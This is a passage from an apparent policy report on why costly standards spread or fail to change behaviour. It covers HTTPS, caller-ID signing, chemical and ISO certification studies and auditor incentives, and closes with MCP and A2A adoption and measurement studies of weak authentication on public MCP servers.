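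### HTTPS and the browser warning

HTTPS encrypts the connection between a browser and a website and lets the browser verify that it has reached the site whose name the visitor typed. The site needs a certificate for this, which is a signed statement that links the site's name to its key. The site's owner pays for the certificate and its installation. Visitors gain the most, because nobody between them and the site can read their passwords or alter the page.

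In 2006 HTTPS looked like another failure. Ozment and Schechter reported that certificates cost between $20 and almost $1,000, and that fewer than 300,000 were in use, while .com alone had 40 million domain names. Visa and Mastercard imposed a partial mandate by requiring online merchants to use HTTPS. Merchants and banks complied, but they were too few to lead the remaining sites to adopt it.

Two changes then changed the incentives of ordinary site owners. In late 2015, Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, began issuing free certificates, with software that could install and renew them automatically. In January 2017, Google's Chrome browser began labelling unencrypted pages "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the label to all unencrypted pages. By Google's count, HTTPS carried 30 to 45 percent of page visits in Chrome in 2015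 and 95 to 99 percent by about 2020. In October 2025, Google said growth had largely levelled off since then, and announced that Chrome would start asking users' permission before opening a public site without HTTPS.

The free certificate and the warning probably worked only in combination. Suppose a small website earns $2,000 a year and a warning would reduce that by 1 percent, or $20. The owner will put up with the warning if HTTPS costs $100 a year, but will install HTTPS if it takes only $10 worth of effort. Without the warning, even $10 might have seemed too much to spend on a risk that fell mainly on visitors.

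The rise had other causes in the same years, so we can't tell from it how much each change contributed. Google's search engine had given encrypted sites a slight preference since 2014, and the main browsers supported HTTP/2, a faster version of the web's protocol, only over encrypted connections. The extra speed was a bundled benefit of the kind Ozment and Schechter recommended, because a site got it no matter how few others had adopted HTTPS.

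The timing of the warnings also fits their model. A browser that blocked unencrypted pages in 2006 would have cut its users off from most of the web, and they would have switched to another one. As fewer sites remained unencrypted, Google could make Chrome stricter with less risk of losing users.

HTTPS may even have weakened the case for DNSSEC. Ozment and Schechter hoped to bundle DNSSEC with a record that told browsers always to use HTTPS for a particular site. Browser makers later did this without DNSSEC, by letting the site itself send the instruction and by shipping browsers with a list of sites that require encryption. HTTPS also catches many of the attacks that DNSSEC was meant to prevent, because a visitor sent to the wrong server will normally get a certificate error. Signing may therefore bring many domain owners too little benefit even if everyone else signs, in which case there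 is no critical mass to reach.

### STIR/SHAKEN and signed caller identity

Fraudsters can make a false number appear on the phone they are calling, which helps them pose as a bank or a government office. STIR/SHAKEN is a set of standards for detecting this. The provider that puts a call onto an internet-based phone network attaches a signature and a grade. An A means the provider knows its customer and has verified the customer's right to use the number. A B means it knows the customer but hasn't verified that right. A C means it can vouch for neither, often because the call came from abroad. The recipient's provider checks the signature and can use the grade in deciding whether to block the call or label it as spam.

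The caller's provider pays for the signing and vetting, but the benefit goes mostly to the person called and to the bank whose number the fraudster would have used. Vetting can also lose the provider money. In comments quoted in the FCC's proposed rules, *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), the company Numeracle points out that carriers earn money from call volume, regardless of the calls' integrity.

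Congress therefore made the standard compulsory in a 2019 law, which set a deadline of June 30, 2021, according to the FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Performs Required Evaluation of STIR/SHAKEN Implementation Extensions* (2025). Small providers got up to two more years. The law applies only to the parts of a network that use internet technology, because the signature can't travel over older equipment.

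TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports that 54.8 percent of calls carried a signature when they arrived that month, a new high. The signed share had fallen from 49 percent in October 2024 to 38 percent in September 2025. TransNexus sells call-authentication software and collects its figures from hundreds of providers that use it, so its sample may differ from the whole market. In 2025, TNS, which analyses calls for carriers, found that about 85 percent of traffic between the largest American carriers was signed, compared with 17.5 percent between smaller ones.

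Older equipment explains part of the shortfall, because a call can lose its signature when it crosses a non-internet section of the network. TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy* counted eight organisations that raised this problem with the FCC, some of which suspect that fraudsters' providers route calls this way on purpose. Replacing the equipment would fix this, but Law360's *Rural Telecom Providers Worried Over IP Transition Costs* reports rural carriers' objection that they would bear a disproportionate share of the cost while larger carriers got the benefits.

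Many of the grades are wrong, which is a more worrying problem for anyone drawing lessons for AI. The American Bankers Association and its partners analysed 12,900 calls that illegally used the numbers of large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and more than half had an A or a B. Another provider, Lingo Telecom, gave an A to 3,978 calls with a fake recording of President Biden's voice, relying on a customer's general assurance that the customer was entitled to use the numbers. The standard makes this possible because it lets each provider decide what counts as a legitimate right to use a number.

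The grades still contain some information. TransNexus identified 1.6 percent of A-grade calls as robocalls in August 2026, compared with 3.8 percent of B-grade calls and 7.8 percent of C-grade calls. But an A is nearly worthless on calls from the ten providers with the highest share of robocalls in their signed traffic, because 71 percent of their signed calls had one.

### What moved adoption

Private benefit is the most likely reason that so many address holders publish RPKI claims. Their claims cover almost 60 percent of address blocks, compared with secure delegation of 7 percent for DNSSEC, and a holder that publishes a claim protects its own property. But publishing is also cheap because the registries do most of the work, so the comparison can't separate a high benefit from a low cost. Nor does private benefit always lead to wider adoption. Ozment and Schechter describe how companies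 adopted IPsec, a standard for encrypting internet traffic, to let employees reach the office network from outside. That use was valuable without any outside adopters, and for the same reason it did little to spread IPsec elsewhere. (Its designers also bundled it with IPv6, which was slow to spread itself.)

A gatekeeper is a company or body that adopters have to go through to reach others. Browser makers were gatekeepers for websites, and HTTPS is the clearest success among the four cases. The card companies were gatekeepers too, but only for merchants. DNSSEC has lacked a gatekeeper willing to act. A browser that warned about unsigned names would warn about most of the web, and people would learn to ignore the warnings. The companies that sell domain names compete on price, so they have little reason to add a feature that customers don't request.

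The best evidence for subsidies comes from comparing top-level domains. APNIC Labs reported in 2023 that owners had used DNSSEC to sign about 60 percent of names ending in .nl, the Dutch domain, but only 4.3 percent of those ending in .com. It credited the Dutch figure to incentives that included money. The technology is the same in both domains, so its difficulty can't explain a gap this large. But the Dutch registry may differ from .com's in other ways, such as having closer relations with the companies that sell its names, so we can't attribute the whole gap to payments. Signing also benefits visitors only if their resolvers check the signatures, which the 60 percent figure doesn't measure.

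A legal mandate clearly increased call signing. TNS (2023) found that signed traffic from carriers outside the seven largest rose more than 20 percent as the June 30, 2023 deadline passed, while signed traffic overall rose 3 percent from the previous quarter. The timing and the difference between the groups are hard to explain without the deadline, since most large carriers had been under the mandate for two years. The FCC justified extending the mandate to small carriers partly by network effects, according to TransNexus' *FCC sends STIR/SHAKEN report to U.S. Congress*. That argument is sound because each additional signer makes an unsigned call more suspicious.

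But the mandate has done much more to get calls signed than to ensure careful vetting. Five years after the first deadline, the FCC is still working out how to make signatures reliably carry the meaning defined in the standard. In May 2026 it proposed to specify how a provider must verify a customer's right to a number, to make providers investigate the companies they accept calls from, and to have them block unsigned calls that arrive over internet connections. It also proposed to ban routing a call over old equipment when a better route is available.

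Technical difficulty is the usual alternative explanation for DNSSEC's slow spread. Early software was complicated and mistakes were common. APNIC says the tools have improved massively since then, yet adoption has continued to rise slowly. CircleID compared sectors and found that the adoption rate was more than 13 percentage points higher for government domains outside the United States than for large technology companies, which have some of the best DNS engineers. Skill helped, but it wasn't the best predictor of adoption. Difficulty may still deter small owners, who have no DNS engineers.

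Fear of outages is harder to dismiss. If a domain's owner replaces a key incorrectly, the domain stops working for everyone whose resolver checks signatures. Qrator Labs' *Designed to protect, difficult to deploy* lists Slack and several countries' domains among those that have suffered outages from DNSSEC errors. Careful operators can avoid such outages, and CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* describes how the latest change of the root's main key went smoothly. But specialists spent years preparing for that change, and most companies give their domain names less attention.

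This fear comes partly from who bears the harm. Suppose signing a name would prevent an attack that has a 0.1 percent chance of happening each year and would cost the owner $10,000 and visitors $50,000. Suppose it also adds a 1 percent chance of an outage that would cost the owner $2,000. The owner saves an expected $10 from attacks and loses an expected $20 from outages, so it won't sign even if the software is free, although signing would save visitors an expected $50. The fear is reasonable, but the owner would accept the risk of an outage if it also had to pay for visitors' losses from an attack. Internet providers face a similar choice about checking signatures, because customers may blame them when a badly signed site fails to load but opens on a friend's network.

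### Where the comparison with AI weakens

HTTPS is the most encouraging of the four cases for anyone who wants a costly AI standard to spread without a law. Chrome could warn billions of people about unencrypted sites because a browser can check in a fraction of a second whether a site has a valid certificate. Resolvers can also verify DNSSEC signatures automatically, and researchers can measure DNSSEC adoption without anyone's permission. But a cloud company or app store that wanted to warn its customers about careless AI developers would first have to identify them by reading internal documents and interviewing staff, which the developers would have to allow.

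A signed risk assessment, like the signed label that Wasi and colleagues propose, could still be a bad one. STIR/SHAKEN already has this problem, because a machine can check that a provider gave a call an A but can't check how well the provider vetted its customer. AI risk management has much more in common with the vetting than with the signature. (Some AI standards, such as those for authentication between software agents, are closer to the signature.)

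Outsiders can still check some of what a developer does, such as whether it has published a safety report and how its model responds to dangerous requests. A gatekeeper could base a warning on these checks, but developers might then concentrate on whatever the gatekeeper measured, as some phone providers have learned to give every call an A attestation.

Phone regulators also have the advantage that they can often detect bad vetting from its results. Investigators trace illegal calls back from one provider to the next until they find where the calls entered the network. ZipDX, a firm that does this kind of analysis, told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80 percent of the illegal calls it examined, although almost 11,000 providers are registered. In November 2026 the FCC banned eight providers that had ignored several tracing requests and gave all other providers two days to stop accepting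 their calls, according to Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026). The penalty is severe because a phone provider depends on other providers to connect its calls.

Few AI developers depend on their competitors in this way, although many depend on cloud companies for computing power. The harms AI developers cause, like those of the biased hiring tool, are also often harder to trace. Tracing works best for frequent harms, such as fraud by chatbots, because enough cases could accumulate to show whose products cause more trouble. It offers very little protection against a rare disaster.

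## Studies of whether certified process standards change behaviour

A compatibility standard has largely done its job once most phone makers follow it, because their phones connect. A safety standard matters only if companies behave differently after adopting it. It can achieve nothing even if a whole industry adopts it, just as some phone providers adopted call signing and then gave almost every call an A, the highest rating.

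Researchers have studied this question mostly for pollution and workplace accidents, where governments were already collecting figures on harm. Certified companies might have better figures because careful companies are more likely to seek a certificate, which researchers call selection, or because getting the certificate makes companies more careful, which is the effect policymakers want.

Suppose certified factories have 8 injuries a year for every 100 workers and uncertified ones have 10. If the figures were also 8 and 10 before any factory had a certificate, certification prevented nothing, although a buyer could still use the certificate to find a safer supplier. If both groups started at 10, certification may have prevented a fifth of the injuries in certified factories. Difference-in-differences, a common method, compares the change in certified factories with the change in similar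 uncertified ones over the same period. Its estimate is biased if the two groups would have changed at different rates without certification.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the entire chemical industry. Five years later, the industry's main American trade association created Responsible Care, a programme which all its members had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying how much. No outsider had to check the results, and by the late 1990s the association had never expelled a member for failing to follow the codes.

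King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. American factories have to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government, and King and Lenox weighted 246 of these chemicals by toxicity. They then predicted each facility's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry, and gave a poor score to any facility that emitted more than predicted. This way, a large paint factory didn't score poorly just for being large.

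Firms with poor scores were more likely to belong to the programme, as were larger and better-known firms. Membership was therefore, if anything, a sign of a dirtier company, the opposite of what a buyer would hope.

Members also improved their scores more slowly than non-members between 1990 and 1996. The yearly difference was small, about a ninth of the standard deviation of yearly changes across firms. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant. But that test is weak because it relies only on the few firms that joined or left after 1990.

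The comparison of the periods before and after the launch is more informative. After 1990, non-members' annual rate of emissions reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. This difference remained significant with the same control for lasting differences between firms.

The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade. Without a comparison with non-members, the association could have credited Responsible Care with the reduction.

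King and Lenox considered some explanations more favourable to the programme. Members might have reported their emissions more fully than other firms, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The programme might also have drawn campaigners' attention to companies outside it, pushing those companies to improve. That would be a benefit of the programme, but it would make the programme look less effective when members were compared with non-members.

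King and Lenox's explanation is that companies could join for the reputation and skip the effort. A fishing village suffers directly if it overfishes, whereas pollution hurt chemical companies mainly by damaging the industry's reputation. A trade association can protect that reputation by changing what people think, without reducing the pollution. King and Lenox suggested that such programmes may need penalties from "informed outsiders". They contrasted Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's own safety institute, which twice sent its assessment of a plant to the government regulator. In one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

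By 2002 the chemical industry had replaced its old codes with a management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business), King writes that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox played a direct role in the programme's reform.

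### ISO 14001 and obedience to the law

ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, sets no limit on pollution either. But a facility must pass an outside audit to get a certificate, and another every year to keep it.

Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), tested whether the certificate has the effect their theory of clubs predicts. They examined 3,709 American facilities subject to air pollution law, of which 151 had a certificate by the end of 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed each facility as out of compliance.

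The paper reports that certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4 percent of the time and uncertified ones 12.5 percent. The gap is small, and the figures are doubtful because the paper also gives 11.4 percent as the average for all facilities. Few facilities in the sample were certified, so the overall average should be close to 12.5 percent.

The paper's main estimate, which adjusts for selection, is much larger. Potoski and Prakash conclude that certification reduced the time out of compliance by 7.7 percentage points, with a margin of error of nearly 7 points either way. They first predict which facilities would join from characteristics such as size, past violations and inspections. They then find that the other factors that led facilities to join also tended to go with breaking the law. The adjustment raises the estimate because it treats certified facilities as more prone to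 violations than they appear. Taken literally, the result means that certified facilities would have been out of compliance about 19 percent of the time without their certificates.

The adjustment relies partly on assuming that a facility's total emissions affect whether it seeks a certificate but don't directly affect whether it breaks the law. Potoski and Prakash defend this assumption by pointing out that American air rules mostly prescribe equipment and procedures, not quantities. But a plant that emits more may have more equipment that can fail. Potoski and Prakash say the result doesn't depend on this assumption, but without it the model has to separate the effect of certification from selection using only an assumed statistical distribution for the unmeasured factors.

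Their evidence on who joined is less dependent on the model. Facilities with middling legal records were the most likely to get certified, and those that always or never complied were the least likely. Frequent inspections also made certification more likely. That fits the idea that companies want the certificate partly to impress regulators, but it raises a problem for the outcome measure. Regulators decide who is out of compliance, and the nine whom Potoski and Prakash interviewed thought well of ISO 14001. An inspector who trusts a certified plant might give it more time to fix a fault, which would improve its record without cleaning the air. (One of the nine said that very few regulators would give certified plants an automatic pass.)

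*Covenants with weak swords*, a second paper by Potoski and Prakash, partly answers this worry because it measures pollution itself. They find that, among more than 3,000 American facilities, certified ones cut their emissions more than others did. Companies report those emissions themselves, but the figures don't depend on a regulator's goodwill.

### Certificates and injuries at work

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) examined whether adopting ISO 9001, which has no safety aim, affected workplace injuries. Written procedures might prevent accidents, or they might make work more repetitive and cause strain injuries. The study matched companies in California that adopted the standard with similar companies that didn't, nearly 1,000 in all. Injury rates fell slightly among the adopters relative to their matches, but the total cost of injuries did not.

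Companies' safety records seem to have had little influence on whether they adopted ISO 9001. According to the online appendix to *Quality Management and Job Quality*, a company's injury rate over the previous two years did not significantly predict adoption. It is harder to rule out that companies with better business prospects were more likely to adopt the standard. Adopters were much more likely to survive, and those that survived grew faster. The standard might have helped them, or companies might seek certification when they expect to grow.

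OHSAS 18001, since replaced by ISO 45001, was a standard for managing health and safety at work, aimed directly at preventing injuries. In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) combined certification records with injury figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics for 1995 to 2016. They found that workplaces that went on to get certified already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. Certification then reduced cases by a further 20 percent relative to a matched group, and reduced cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24 percent.

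LRQA's *Organisational benefits of having a certified Occupational Health & Safety management system*, an interview about an earlier version of the study, gives more detail on which workplaces adopted the standard. LRQA sells certification, so it has an interest in the result. Its guest said that ten certifiers supplied records of just over 1,300 certificates, and that each additional injury or illness at a workplace was associated with 21 percent lower odds of the workplace adopting the standard within two years.

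A Danish study of the same standard reached a different conclusion. *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 805 workplaces that adopted certified safety management systems with 12,297 matched workplaces that didn't. The adopters' risk of a severe accident was 14 percent lower two years before certification and 15 percent lower three years after it, so the gap barely changed. The study also found no fall in reportable accidents overall.

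Dyreborg and colleagues acknowledge that selection may not explain all of the early advantage. A factory that wants a certificate has to prepare for its first audit, perhaps by fitting guards to its machines and training its staff. If this happens more than two years before certification, part of the standard's effect will look like a pre-existing difference in a study that starts counting later.

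The Danish certificates seem to have reflected real safety work. Uhrenholdt Madsen, Vester Thorsen and colleagues (2022) surveyed 4,202 workplaces and found that certified ones reported more safety work, in both procedures and practical measures. These are the workplaces' own reports, and a survey taken at one time can't show whether the extra work came before the certificate. But a certified company can evidently do more about safety than uncertified ones without its accident rate falling any further.

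### How certificates spread and when they are hollow

Many companies seek certificates to satisfy customers, not only to improve their own work, so we can't assume that they will make the improvements. Corbett (2006), in *Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 Certification Through Supply Chains*, used a survey of more than 5,000 firms in nine countries to study how these quality standards spread. European companies were the first to certify in large numbers. Companies elsewhere that exported to Europe followed, and some then asked their domestic suppliers to certify too. Environmental certificates have spread through similar demands. For example, Potoski and Prakash mention that Ford required its suppliers to get ISO 14001 certification.

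When a few large buyers require certification, the requirement can spread through several layers of suppliers and across borders. But a supplier needs only the certificate to keep such a customer, so whether it also changes how it works depends on what the customer can see.

Christmann and Taylor (2006), in *Firm Self-Regulation through International Certifiable Standards*, studied 170 companies in China that held ISO 9000 certificates. Some had built the standard into their daily work, while others mostly prepared for audits and otherwise carried on as before. Companies followed the standard more fully when their customers cared about it, monitored them and seemed likely to punish a failure. That fits the earlier argument that buyers enforce a standard mainly where a failure would hurt them. The companies reported on themselves, so they probably overstated how fully they followed the standard.

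### Who chooses and pays the auditor

All these certificates depend on auditors, and in most schemes the company under audit chooses and pays its auditor. This creates a conflict of interest, because an auditor who fails too many clients may lose them to a more lenient competitor. Defenders of the system reply that auditors also have a reputation to protect and that accreditation bodies supervise them. A randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested the effect of removing this conflict of interest.

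Gujarat required heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and sent the results to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on 473 of these plants for two years. About half of them, chosen by lot, continued to pick and pay their own auditors. For the other half, the researchers changed several things at once:

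- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent other engineers to repeat a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

The researchers also had independent engineers measure emissions at plants that still chose their own auditors. The auditors reported that 7 percent of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while the engineers found that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, a pattern that innocent measurement errors would not produce.

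Under the new rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Some firms audited plants under both the old and new rules during the same period, and they reported more truthfully under the new ones. This is strong evidence that the incentives mattered, since the auditors' skill and equipment were the same in both cases. Pollution from the plants also fell by about 0.2 standard deviations, mostly because the worst polluters cut their emissions.

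This experiment separates selection from effect more cleanly than any other study discussed here, because plants did not choose which system they were under. It tested emissions auditing, not a management standard, but auditors face the same temptation whenever the certificate's holder pays for it. In the earlier example of a certificate worth 2, auditors had to catch half of the cheats to keep firms honest. The auditors hired by Gujarat's plants reported at most about one violator in eight. Not every certifier is this lax, and one with a valuable international name has more to lose than a small local laboratory. But nobody knew how inaccurate the Gujarat reports were until someone else repeated the measurements, and certification schemes rarely pay for that.

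We can't tell from the experiment which of the changes mattered most, because the plants received them all together. Assigning auditors at random, for instance, might do much less on its own. The plants also had a reason to respond to honest reports, because the regulator could impose costly penalties, including closure. Without the threat of penalties, honest audits might measure pollution more accurately but not reduce it.

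### Why the results conflict

The main observational studies differ in who joined as well as in what happened afterwards.

| Standard | Study | Who joined | After joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | King and Lenox | Dirtier firms | No faster improvement than non-members, perhaps slower |
| ISO 14001 | Potoski and Prakash | Facilities with middling legal records | 7.7 points less time out of compliance, after adjustment |
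| ISO 9001 | Levine and Toffel | Little sign of selection on injuries | Slightly lower injury rate, no fall in injury costs |
| OHSAS 18001, US | Viswanathan and colleagues | Safer workplaces | 20 percent fewer injuries and illnesses |
| OHSAS 18001, Denmark | Dyreborg and colleagues | Safer workplaces, or ones that improved early | No further fall in accidents |

Outside auditing is the most popular explanation for why ISO 14001 seems to have worked better than Responsible Care. Potoski and Prakash suggest that audits deter companies from shirking, while the management system helps those that break rules out of ignorance. This is a reasonable guess, and the Gujarat experiment supports the general idea that checking matters. But Potoski and Prakash say they have no direct evidence of why ISO 14001 worked, and the ISO 14001 and Responsible Care studies cover different industries and years.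 They also use different statistical methods, which affects the comparison. Without the adjustment for selection, the ISO 14001 result would be about one percentage point, too small for most people to consider a success.

Auditing can't explain the disagreement over OHSAS 18001, since both countries had outside certifiers. Chance may explain some of it, because the Danish estimates have a margin of roughly 12 percent either way, so the study could have missed a modest improvement after certification. The two studies also counted different things. The Danish study focused mainly on severe accidents, while the American result is clearest for injuries and illnesses as a whole. According to the LRQA interview, the earlier version of the American study had only imprecise evidence on the most severe cases.

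Changes in reporting may also affect the result. American employers record their own injuries, and David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety agency, told Congress that the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates its survey captures only 40 to 70 percent of them. If a factory recorded 70 percent of its injuries before certification and 56 percent after, it would appear 20 percent safer even if just as many people got hurt. Certification could equally lead a factory to record injuries more carefully, and then the true effect would be larger than 20 percent. The published result does not show which is more likely, but severe accidents are harder to hide, so I would give the Danish finding more weight for those.

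The kind of company that seeks certification also varies between countries. In two smaller Spanish studies mentioned in the LRQA interview, companies that sought safety certificates had worse accident records than those that didn't, the reverse of the American and Danish pattern. A company might seek a certificate because it is already good at safety and the audit will be easy, or because a run of accidents has alarmed its customers. A buyer therefore can't assume that a certified supplier is safer without knowing why companies in that market get certified.

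The effect of certification also seems to depend on the kind of work. Lafuente and Abad, in *Analysis of the relationship between the adoption of the OHSAS 18001*, compared Spanish companies that do routine work with those that work project by project. The benefits differed between sectors and were weaker where workers relied on unwritten know-how and the consequences of accidents were hard to see. Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, studied 211 certified manufacturers listed on American stock markets. Safety, sales growth and profitability all improved after certification, and the gains were larger in companies with complex operations whose parts depended closely on each other. AI development is complex and closely connected, but it also relies on unwritten know-how and changes from project to project, so the two studies suggest opposite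 conclusions about how much it would benefit.

### What AI lacks

These researchers could measure the harm companies caused. King and Lenox had reports covering more than 95 percent of the chemical industry's production, including three years of reports from before the programme began. They wrote that such a study would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI has no comparable record of harm for each developer, so a study of ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for AI, would have trouble establishing even how much harm companies caused before they were certified.

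Some AI harms can be counted. An auditor can run the same job applications through a hiring tool before and after its developer gets certified, and compare how often the tool rejects women. Researchers could study chatbot fraud in a similar way if companies had to report it. Rare harms are harder to study, because a study with two equally large groups would need more than 600 harmful events in total to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent reduction. Workplace injuries easily reach that number, but this method is unsuitable for AI disasters because hundreds would have to happen first.

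A comparison group is also harder to find for AI. California had hundreds of similar companies without ISO 9001, but only a few developers build the most advanced models. If they all adopted a standard in the same year, any change afterwards could come from the standard, new technology or public pressure. It would help if companies adopted the standard at different times, especially the many that build products on top of those models.

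Even a well-measured success in another industry might not carry over to AI, because factories usually know how to prevent the harms they cause, while AI developers often don't, however thorough their procedures. A management system can help factories remember to maintain a filter or train a machine operator, and ISO 14001 could help companies obey air pollution rules that already existed. Potoski and Prakash do not claim that it would have worked if those rules had been weaker.

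The Gujarat experiment may be easier to imitate than the studies of injuries, since it measured both whether auditors told the truth and whether pollution fell. A certification scheme for AI could assign auditors at random, pay them from a common fund and have a second team repeat some of their work. The second team could rerun any tests of a model on the same version. But two honest auditors might disagree about whether a risk assessment was thorough, so the scheme would first have to find out how often this happens.

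## How AI agent protocols spread and their security lagged

AI has its own compatibility standards, which connect AI agents to outside tools and services. These standards have spread widely enough to measure, although nobody can yet compare certified and uncertified AI developers the way researchers compared factories. The best-known standard also has rules for logging in. A developer who adopts it needs the connection to work on the first day but can put off the security.

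### What the protocols do

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released in November 2024. It gives AI applications a uniform way to use outside software. A program called an MCP server connects to that software and provides "tools", functions the model can call.

Suppose you ask an AI assistant to find last week's meeting notes in Notion, an online workspace. The assistant's application connects to a Notion MCP server and requests a list of its tools. Each tool has a name, a plain-language description and a specification of the inputs it needs. The model chooses a search tool from the descriptions, and the application sends the server a call with your search terms. The server runs the search in your Notion account and returns the results, which the model uses to write its answer. Because the server can access your account,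 it should check who is making the request.

Without a common protocol, developers would have to write a separate connector for every pairing of assistant and service. Ten assistants and 100 services would need 1,000 connectors. With MCP, each assistant and each service needs only one, so 110 are enough. A new server makes every assistant more useful, and a new assistant gives service owners another reason to build one. This is the indirect network effect that Katz and Shapiro described for computers and software.

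Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that lets agents work with each other. *A New Chapter for A2A* (A2A Protocol, 2026) explains that an agent publishes an "agent card" listing what it can do and how to contact it. An agent from another company can read the card and delegate a task to that agent. For example, your assistant might use MCP to check your calendar and A2A to hand the flight booking to an airline's agent.

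### From one company's project to a shared standard

MCP began as an internal project at Anthropic, but competitors soon supported it. The Agentic AI Foundation (2025) describes OpenAI as an early adopter and lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the products that use the protocol. On December 9, 2025, Anthropic donated MCP to the new foundation, which it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block under the Linux Foundation. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also joined. By the time A2A moved to the foundation in August 2026, more than 150 organisations backed it.

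In Katz and Shapiro's model, a dominant firm will often resist compatibility. Perhaps no AI company was dominant enough in 2024 to gain from keeping its connectors to itself. The donation also eased companies' worry that a rival might change its protocol after they had built on it. Amazon said at the launch that a neutral home lets developers invest in MCP with confidence. In the connector game, one firm could pay the other to accept its preferred standard, and giving up control of the standard is a similar concession.

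MCP became the industry's usual choice in about a year, though no law required it. The European safety standards meant to support the AI Act have moved much more slowly. MCP also spread far faster than IPv6. A company that adds an MCP server can keep all its existing software and makes its service available to several popular assistants at once.

The usual adoption figures are less informative than they look. In December 2025, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) blog reported more than 97 million monthly downloads of the software kits for building with MCP. But automated systems often download a kit each time they rebuild or test a program, so one busy project can account for thousands of downloads, and some downloaded kits are never used in a finished product. The blog also counted 10,000 "active" servers, but the foundation's announcement on the same day called them "published" servers, a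 weaker claim because a published server may have no users.

Membership is an even poorer measure of use. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) had 305 members by October 22, 2026, including a Canadian bank, the Gates Foundation, several universities and NIST. Some may run thousands of agents and others none. An organisation can join to influence a standard or just to monitor it. None of these numbers shows how often agents use the protocols, or whether they do so securely.

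### Two studies of MCP security

A server can control access in several ways. The most thorough of the common methods is OAuth, the standard used when an app requests access to your calendar, for example. You approve the request with the service that holds your account, and the app receives a token instead of your password. The token is a digital pass that can be limited to certain actions and a short time. A simpler method is a static key, a fixed secret that works for anyone who has it.

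Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, looked for MCP servers that anyone can reach over the internet. They found 28,715 candidates through two search engines for security researchers and sent each one the message that opens an MCP session. They counted the 7,973 that replied correctly as live servers. Of these, 40.55 percent exposed their tools without any login, 29 percent used static keys and 30.45 percent used OAuth.

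They then tested 119 of the OAuth servers in detail and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. Many could have exposed private information or let a stranger take over an account. The researchers stopped before entering anyone else's account, so their count does not measure actual break-ins.

"Every server" means only those 119, which are far from a random sample. Zhou and colleagues tested only servers that let new applications register automatically, because registering by hand with each server would have taken too long. The most common flaws were in automatic registration and affected 115 of the 119. Even without them the result would be poor, since 102 servers had flaws in another category, mostly missing checks during login. The researchers also had to leave out 316 servers that were behind strict corporate access controls, and those servers may well be more secure.

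For the second study, *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), an independent researcher scanned for servers four times in July 2026. Padilla drew on eleven sources, including search engines, code-sharing sites and directories of MCP servers, and confirmed 640 live servers. Of the 414 that Padilla audited, 380 (91.8 percent) lacked OAuth.

| | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
|---|---|---|
| Live servers confirmed | 7,973 | 640 |
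| Lacked OAuth | 69.55% of all confirmed servers | 91.8% of the 414 audited |
| Required no credential | 40.55% of all confirmed servers | 22.8% of the 464 found in one scan |

Padilla found a higher share of servers without OAuth but a lower share that required no credential at all. The two measures are easy to confuse, and Padilla's paper at one point calls the 91.8 percent of servers without OAuth "unauthenticated", although some of them used keys.

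Padilla's selection of servers probably explains much of the gap in the OAuth figures. The audit left out servers that refused access without a login, which are the most likely to use OAuth. Suppose 300 of 1,000 servers use OAuth, and 240 of those refuse the scanner access while all the others allow it. The audit then covers 760 servers, of which 700, or 92 percent, lack OAuth. Counting all 1,000 would give 70 percent, so the same population could produce a figure close to either study's. Zhou and colleagues' 69.55 percent is the better estimate for servers on the public internet, though their search could have missed servers behind firewalls. Neither study covers the servers that people run on their own computers, which outsiders can't reach.

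### Whether the costs fall on others

Zhou and colleagues think that many developers built only the minimum needed for interoperability and left important security checks unfinished. That is what the earlier comparison between a phone and a risk assessment would lead us to expect. If a server gets the message format wrong, the first call fails and the developer fixes it. If it lacks a login, every call succeeds, and its users even save a step. (The studies can't show how much better developers followed the compatibility rules, because both counted only servers that gave a correct MCP reply.)

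In some cases the harm would clearly fall on others. One of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues examined gave access to a company's customer database. The company had meant it for internal use but had left out the login by mistake, so anyone who could connect could read more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. The customers had no part in the mistake and no way to discover it. But the company was also exposing its own sales records and risking its reputation, so the harm would not fall only on others.

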